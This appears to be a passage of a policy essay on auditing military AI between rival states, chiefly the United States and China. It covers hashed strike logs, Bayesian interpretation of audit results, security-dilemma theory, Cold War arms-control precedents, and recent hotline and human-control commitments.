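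Militaries have substantial reasons for keeping such records secret. The records may reveal weaknesses to an enemy, or contain an ally's intelligence or a supplier's trade secrets. They could also expose soldiers to prosecution and the state to claims for compensation. Avoiding liability is a poor reason for secrecy, but people who expect their incident reports to reach a court may stop writing them, which would harm safety. Civil aviation tries to avoid this by separating accident investigations from inquiries into blame. If military AI followed the same rule, victims might get the technical logs but not the candid reports.

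Copying the IAEA's confidentiality rules would leave victims with very little information, because the agency may release inspection data to outsiders only in summary, and only if the states concerned agree. An AI inspectorate could help without seeing the records. Each day the armed force would send it a hash of that day's strike files. If a court later obtained the files, in closed session if necessary, it could check them against the hash to confirm that nobody had altered them since. The state could still refuse to hand over the files, and a unit could leave a strike out of them before they were hashed.

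## Whether audits would reduce misperception between rivals

A hashed strike file can help a court after people have died, but the main argument for auditing strategic AI is that it might prevent far more deaths by giving nuclear-armed rivals less reason to assume the worst about each other's systems. For that to happen, the inspections must be accurate, and the government that receives the inspectors' report must believe it and act less fearfully as a result.

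### How a precaution becomes a threat

Country A might know that country B has put AI into its missile-warning system, but not whether the software can launch missiles without a human decision. If it can, one false alarm in B might kill millions of people in A. A's planners therefore put more bombers on alert and give their own officers less time to check a warning. B sees the bombers, cannot tell whether A is protecting itself or preparing to strike, and speeds up its own decisions, perhaps by automating another step. Neither government thinks it has done anything aggressive, but a false alarm in either country is now more likely to start a war.

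The Soviet Union gave its rivals grounds for this kind of suspicion in the 1980s by building Perimeter, a system for relaying launch orders if a nuclear strike cut off the leadership. The American public learned of it only in 1993, and it became known as the Dead Hand, which implied that no person was involved. By most accounts, a small crew in a bunker still had to make the final decision. An inspector who traced the crew's controls could have cleared up much of the confusion.

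A cyber attack could set off the same sequence faster. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) gives an example from Jiang, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai. One country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity. The other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before it understands what happened.

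A security dilemma arises when a state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure, and their reaction may leave it no safer than before. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and states cannot tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Military AI is hard to classify as offensive or defensive, since a program that merges radar tracks could serve a defensive warning centre or help plan a first strike.

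*Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (Jervis, 1976) describes habits of mind that make misperception worse. Leaders tend to see a rival's behaviour as more planned and coordinated than it is, overlook how threatening their own defences look from outside, and fit new evidence to what they already believe. A general with these habits might mistake a fault in a rival's military software for an order from the rival's president.

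Jervis also warned that reassurance is not always wise. Although threats make a frightened rival more dangerous, concessions will encourage a rival that is looking for an opportunity. An audit has an advantage over a one-sided concession because A can inspect B's system without giving up its own weapons.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let machines decide on a nuclear launch, and that AI raises the risk of war through arms racing and miscalculation. If so, a state that suspects its rival of automating launch decisions is probably wrong, and an audit could help by showing this. But because violations would be rare, inspectors will also raise many false alarms for each real violation they find.

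### Capability, procedure and intent

Inspectors can correct some mistaken beliefs about what a rival's system can do, such as whether it could launch missiles without officers' approval. They can also correct some beliefs about the rival's procedures, such as who reviews an alarm and how long the review takes in an exercise.

An audit cannot show what a leader intends. A president could plan a surprise attack in which people make every decision and all the declared software works as registered. Inspectors also cannot promise that officers will follow the audited procedure in a crisis, when a commander may shorten a five-minute review to one minute.

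Accepting an audit may still be some evidence of a state's intent. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Jervis separated signals, which a deceiver can send as easily as an honest state, from indices, which are harder to fake because they are tied to a state's capabilities or aims. A speech about human control is a signal, while opening a launch channel to a rival's engineers is closer to an index, since a state with an automatic launch system would have to disconnect or hide it first. But this is weak evidence of intent, because an aggressive state with no such system would lose little by accepting the audit.

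### How much one result should change a belief

Suppose state A thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival, state B, is hiding a violation. Suppose also that an audit would clear 40% of violators and wrongly flag 5% of compliant states. Out of 1,000 rivals like B, 300 would be violators and 700 would be compliant. The audit would clear 120 violators and 665 compliant states, so if it clears B, A should lower its estimate to 120 out of 785, or about 15%. It would flag 180 violators and 35 compliant states, so if it flags B, A should raise its estimate to 180 out of 215, or about 84%.

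The same audit means something different to a government that starts out more trusting or more suspicious:

| Belief in a violation before the audit | After a pass | After an accusation | Share of accusations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.9% | 20% | 80% |
| 30% | 15% | 84% | 16% |
| 60% | 39% | 95% | 5% |

If the probability of a violation before the audit is 2%, four in five accusations will be wrong. A government that treated each one as proof would create more misperception than it removed, so an agreement covering rare violations needs a second, different test before anyone announces a finding. If the prior probability is 60%, a government will still think a violation fairly likely even after B passes. Two of B's rivals who started with different estimates could therefore read the same report, both reason correctly, and still disagree about what to do.

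If violators pass as often as compliant states, the result tells A nothing about whether its rival is complying. Suppose 300 of 1,000 states are violators and 95% of each group passes. Then 285 violators and 665 compliant states pass, so violators make up 30% of those that pass, the same as A's initial estimate. The audit would require money and access without giving A any reason to worry less.

A useful audit should help A tell compliant states from violators, but it should not lower A's suspicion on average across all hosts. A's estimate of the chance that a host is violating would fall to an average of about 19% for states that comply and rise to about 56% for violators. Before the inspection, A should expect a 79% chance of a pass and a 21% chance of an accusation, and the two resulting estimates, weighted by those chances, still average 30%.

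A state that complies can therefore gain from being audited, but it also risks being falsely accused. With one audit a year, the chance of at least one false accusation in ten years would be about 40%.

Repeated passes help only if the audits miss cheating for different reasons. Three independent passes would lower A from 30% to about 3%. If a cheat that beats the first audit always beats the next two, three passes would leave A at about 17%, slightly higher than after one pass, because some honest states would fail a later audit.

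### Planning for the worst case

All this assumes that governments respond to how likely a threat is, but nuclear planners often respond to threats that are merely possible. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) argues that the more a technology could do, the harder governments find it to set aside worst cases. American planners never really stopped fearing a Soviet first strike, and Russian and Chinese planners worry about an American one today. On this view, good verification is valuable mainly because it lets governments avoid planning for the worst.

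How much a passed audit helps depends on how likely a threat must seem before planners act on it. If A keeps extra bombers on alert whenever it puts the chance of a hidden launch system above 20%, one passed audit is enough for it to stand them down. If the threshold is 10%, A would need two independent passes, which would lower its estimate to about 7%. If A's planners would act on a 1% chance, no realistic series of audits would be enough.

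Panda also complains that writers on AI treat IAEA safeguards and arms-control inspections as if they served the same purpose. The complaint applies to the idea of an IAEA for military AI. The IAEA has useful sampling methods and reporting rules, but missile inspections under the INF Treaty are the better precedent for reassuring a rival.

### Why arms control is rare

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the difficulty of monitoring keeps rivals in expensive arms races that an agreement could prevent. For an agreement to work, each side needs enough access to check whether the other is complying, but that access may also reveal weaknesses that the inspecting side could exploit in a war. Sometimes a limited level of access allows verification without revealing too much. When no such level exists, both sides are better off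 arming, even if each would have kept the agreement.

After the Gulf War, UN inspectors had wide powers in Iraq, and in January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services. Iraq's fear of spying was therefore realistic. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about showing Iran how weak Iraq was than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out. Iraq no longer had the weapons its enemies suspected, but it behaved like a country that did. A state may refuse an audit because it fears spying or wants to hide weakness, so refusal is weaker evidence of guilt than it seems.

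According to Daley, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that some technologies make the problem worse. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise. Biological weapons are the opposite, because the equipment also has peaceful uses and the surrounding plant holds many unrelated commercial secrets. Daley places large AI data centres between the two, since the buildings are visible but the same chips may be used for commercial, intelligence and military work. An early-warning model is closer to the biological end, because it sits inside a command network and an inspector who checks it thoroughly will also learn about the network.

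### Daley's three warnings

Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, tests these ideas on a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Both could keep developing AI, but each would declare any training run above a set size in advance and let the other monitor it. Each would accept monitors in exchange for warning of what the other was doing, a trade that makes sense only if both expect the race to continue. A country that expected a small lead to become a lasting monopoly would rather hide its work from its rival.

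His first warning, like Coe and Vaynman's, is that information that shows compliance tends to reveal military secrets too. To confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, a monitor might ask about chips, how heavily the host uses them, and network traffic. The answers would also show how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

Better analysis also increases the risk that an audit will reveal more than the host intended. AI can spot a forbidden training run in data from which a human analyst would have learned little, but it can also combine the same data with satellite images, hiring records and scientific papers to work out a laboratory's schedule. Because the monitoring state can store whatever it receives, the host also has to consider what future software might extract from it.

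The third warning, from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, is that politicians decide how much certainty is enough. In the test-ban talks of early 1963, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Opponents of a ban pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. How practical this was depended on the geology and the construction work required. Opponents stressed the conditions that made cheating easiest, while supporters stressed how difficult cheating would be and the consequences of being caught.

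Daley's contribution is to show how these problems make one another worse. A host that fears spying gives less data, so the monitors are less certain. Domestic opponents use the uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which revive the host's fear of spying. A better monitoring tool can therefore make an agreement less likely.

This argument is plausible, but Daley does not test it on a series of real negotiations, and some of the historical evidence counts against it. The first American-Soviet limits on strategic missiles, in 1972, became possible partly because reconnaissance satellites let each side count the other's silos without entering them. Better technology helped in that case because counting silos revealed little else. Whether the loop starts seems to depend on how much a check reveals beyond what the inspectors need to know.

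Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is to design each check so that the host can confirm what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Technical teams would test how much information a system leaked under repeated use. He cites recent work that reduced unnecessary disclosure in six limited tasks, but concedes that nobody has shown it would withstand a hostile state. He also wants joint teams to study ways of cheating before negotiations begin, so that opponents cannot raise a new technical objection each time agreement is near. These measures would slow the loop but not stop it.

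### Narrow checks on both sides

A supporter of audits can reply that inspectors need not learn much. They could check one claim and receive only a yes or no, and their own country could accept the same inspection. The INF Treaty supports this reply, since its inspectors learned little from neutron readings beyond the rough number of warheads in a canister.

The reply works well for the gate program that blocks unsigned launch orders, because the host can show the program openly and each side wants the other to have one. It works less well for the warning model, even if no inspector ever sees the weights. Each update needs a new published hash, so a rival would know when the host had changed its software. If the rival saw four changes in the week after a satellite failure, it would infer that the failure had caused trouble. The host could avoid this by publishing a fresh hash every week,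 even when nothing had changed, and mixing in a new random number each time. The rival would then have to wait for an inspection to learn which version was running.

Cyber weapons are even harder to audit because they usually depend on a flaw that the target has not noticed, and an inspector who learned of the flaw could have it repaired the same day. Even with a well-designed information barrier, a military would be unlikely to put such a weapon into a joint computer.

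Reciprocity does not guarantee equal exposure. If country A has 20 command centres and country B has two, inspecting one centre a year in each country would expose 5% of A's centres and half of B's. B might reasonably ask for different terms, which A's legislature might reasonably dislike. B's position resembles that of China, whose nuclear arsenal is much smaller than America's and which has long relied on secrecy to protect it.

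Narrow checks do not reduce suspicion of undeclared systems, but they still help if they cover the system most likely to cause a panic.

### The cost of a false pass

An audit can do harm when a government trusts it too much. Iraq had a clean safeguards record in the 1980s while it worked on a bomb. In the example above, A should put the chance of a violation at 15% after B passes. But suppose B has learned how to beat the test, so that a violator now passes 90% of the time instead of 40%. The correct estimate after a pass is then about 29%, almost unchanged from the original 30%. A still believes the risk has halved and may have stood down its bombers for no good reason.

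The danger grows with time, because B can study a test that stays the same. Inspectors can measure the problem by asking independent teams to try to cheat the audit and recording how often they succeed. If those teams succeed nine times in ten, inspectors should not claim that the audit catches 60% of violators. A state should also avoid precautions that depend entirely on B passing the audit. For example, it could lengthen its own review of warnings while keeping some missiles at sea, so that an error about B's software would not leave it defenceless.

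An audit that wrongly passes a system does less damage when governments keep other sources of information. American officials never relied only on inspectors to track Soviet missiles, and they would keep watching a rival's command centres after an audit.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have taken several steps on military AI since 2024, but no published account of these steps mentions inspectors, shared tests or any other way to check compliance.

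In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, American and Chinese experts proposed going further, drawing on track-two dialogues, which are unofficial talks meant to inform government policy. The News International reports that Jiang wants red lines against AI deciding to use nuclear weapons and against autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems, as well as protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same phrase for different degrees of autonomy.

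Inspectors could partly check the red line on launch decisions by examining the gate. The red line on attacking command systems is far harder to check, because it concerns which targets a secret cyber tool will be used against.

China and the United States adopted some weaker measures when Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

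ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts on the dialogue and the incident channel, which are nearly identical. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. Researchers usually reserve that term for systems far more capable than people, so a narrow reading of the American text would exclude most military software. According to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the dialogue was meant to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. That description emphasizes people who use AI badly, but an incident channel also has to deal with systems that fail.

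US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants the United States and China to be able to warn each other promptly about serious incidents involving their own models. As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, also quotes a much narrower version from the same interview, that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. An automatic response to a network intrusion is a military decision, but few officers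 would call it a major operation. It is also the kind of action that Jiang fears a rival will misread.

The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI always to remain under human control, but the article does not mention an agreement on military decisions. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts Xi's call for safety cooperation with Trump's warning that regulation could hold back innovation.

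Official summaries are selective, so the omission does not show that Xi refused. But Chinese statements also did not affirm what the White House said the two leaders had agreed at their summit in May, that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and that North Korea should give up its nuclear weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. An auditor would need a written text that both governments had published. Bessent's phrases do not specify which decisions count, or whether an officer who has two seconds to cancel an attack is "involved".

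### Hotlines, launch notices and rules at sea

Some analysts doubt that audits between rivals will happen and would start with less demanding measures. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, considers outside audits of military AI unlikely, because openness about how a system works could show an enemy how to corrupt its data. She prefers a mixture of binding commitments, voluntary measures and exchanges of information, for example about how states test their systems. Argüello (2026), in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, adds that an incident channel can work without full trust, but it requires named contacts, agreed procedures and some expectation of a quick reply, all set up before the crisis.

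The Cold War offers evidence on how well such confidence-building measures work. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the two governments set up a direct teletype link the following year. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War in June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the aircraft leaving an American carrier were going to help the ship. The Soviet navy could watch where the aircraft went, so the message was useful even to people who distrusted Johnson.

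A hotline helps less when nobody can check whether the message is true, since a government that had launched a cyber attack on purpose would also call it an accident. It does not help at all if the other side declines to talk. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

A rival can check launch notices against its own radar data. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other at least 24 hours' warning of long-range missile tests, including the launch and impact areas. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending these notices, so this modest measure outlasted the treaty's inspections.

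Notices can also fail to reach the people who need them. In January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a Norwegian research rocket and took it for a possible missile. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached the crews, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. The United States and Russia later agreed to build a joint centre in Moscow for sharing early-warning data, but it never opened.

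The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in 1972, after years in which their warships had harassed each other and sometimes collided. The agreement required ships to keep clear of one another and banned mock attacks, such as aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review complaints. Serious incidents became less common, and during the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 the two fleets shadowed each other in the Mediterranean without a serious collision. Better relations in the early 1970s may explain some of the improvement. The rules did not prevent Soviet ships from deliberately bumping two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988, in a dispute over the right to sail there.

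The agreement needed no inspectorate because each crew could see and photograph what the other did. The same approach could work for drones and uncrewed ships that meet in the open, where it is easy to see whether each side is following a rule such as a minimum distance. But nobody outside a command centre can see whether a warning model has been linked to the launch system.

| Measure | What a rival could learn about military AI | What it exposes | How it fails |
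|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | The owner's explanation, within minutes | Very little | Nobody answers, or nobody believes the answer |
| Advance notice of tests or updates | When to expect unusual behaviour | Timing and pace of work | The notice does not reach the operators |
| Rules for encounters | How drones and ships behave near its own forces | Almost nothing new | A government breaks the rules on purpose |
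| Audit | Whether a declared system has an agreed property | Possibly weaknesses, depending on the check | A violator passes, or an honest state fails |

Hotlines and notices should come first because they are cheap, governments already know how to run them, and they work during a crisis, when an audit would take far too long. Audits are worth their greater cost when a rival cannot observe a fact and has good reason to doubt it, most clearly in the case of the launch channel.

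An audit could also make hotline calls more believable. Suppose B's defensive software disrupts one of A's military networks, and B calls within minutes to say that no officer ordered it. B could send a hash of the software's log during the call and let inspectors examine the log later on a joint computer. A would still have to decide whether to believe the call before the inspection. But B would know that it could not change the log afterwards without inspectors noticing, and that if the log showed an officer's order, A would be less likely to believe its next call.
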